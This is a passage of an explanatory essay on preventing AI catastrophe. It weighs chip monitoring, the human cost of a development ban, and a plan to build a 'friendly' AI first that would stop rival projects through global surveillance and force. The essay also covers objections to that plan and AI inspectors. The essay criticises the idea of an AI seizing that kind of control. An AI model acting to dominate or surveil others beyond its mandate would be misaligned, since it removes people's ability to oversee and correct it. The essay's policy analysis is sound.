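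Abuse is an even more serious problem. A government that could see every conversation could find dissidents more easily than it could find AI researchers, and could make itself very hard to remove. If this led to a permanent tyranny, that would itself be a global catastrophe. Monitoring chips is much less intrusive. Aarne and Petrie think ordinary graphics cards could be exempt. They also suggest a permanent rule that chips may always do small computations, which they compare to a bill of rights. But that rule gets harder to keep as dangerous computations get smaller, which is a good reason to act while training still takes a building full of chips.

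### What prevention would cost

Any effective ban would also stop some work that would have helped people. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 avoidable deaths, or 30 million if it would have prevented half. Weighed against the lives of the eight billion people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points in the first case and about 0.4 in the second.

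If the danger is anywhere near what researchers estimate, a delay easily passes this test if it works, but could fail it if it doesn't. If careful teams obeyed a ban and a reckless one evaded it, people would lose the benefits and might be in more danger than before. How much people lose also depends on how much the ban covers. Aarne and Petrie discuss putting strict rules on chips used for research and looser rules on chips that run existing services, which would let hospitals and companies keep the AI they already have.

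### Building a protective AI first

The rival plan, which Yudkowsky favoured in 2008, is to win the race instead of stopping it, by being first to build a friendly AI that would then protect everyone. This plan needs only one group to succeed, whereas the others require governments to cooperate or threaten one another for decades. Anyone who thinks a ban would be evaded within a few years has good reason to take it seriously.

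Using a friendly AI to stop the other teams would require four things to go right. The team must finish first, its AI must really be friendly, the AI must be able to stop every other project, and rivals must not attack beforehand. If each of these had an 80% chance, given that the ones listed before it went well, all four would happen 41% of the time. Being wrong about friendliness would be worse than finishing second, because the team would cause the catastrophe itself rather than just waste its money and perhaps make the race faster.

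Keep The Future Human argues that a winner would have to stop everyone else from soon getting the same technology. Governments would see this coming and try to seize or destroy the project while they still could. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same objection to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since satellites could easily observe it and China would not simply wait for it to succeed.

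A project run jointly by the major powers might avoid an attack. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject this version too, because nobody yet knows how to make such an AI safe. They compare it to an international group of alchemists, who would be no better at turning lead into gold than one alchemist alone. They also doubt that the managers would keep saying no for decades while researchers promised cures for cancer. As examples, they cite Chernobyl, where operators had tried their safety test three times before the fatal attempt in 1986, and the space shuttle Challenger, whose last flight NASA had postponed three times. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know less about institutions than about AI. Two disasters are also weak evidence, because people don't write histories of the tests that managers kept cancelling.

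Even if the plan worked, the protective AI would have to find and stop every project that might build an unfriendly AI, for as long as people knew how to start one. That would require surveillance and force on at least the scale that makes a global ban alarming, and whoever controlled the AI could use them for other purposes. If nobody controlled it, people would be relying entirely on its makers having got its goals right.

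AI could also protect people without being superintelligent or dominating anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could read a project's code and commands on site and report only whether it was following the rules. Governments might accept them more readily than human inspectors, who could leak secrets, but both sides would have to trust whoever had trained the AI.
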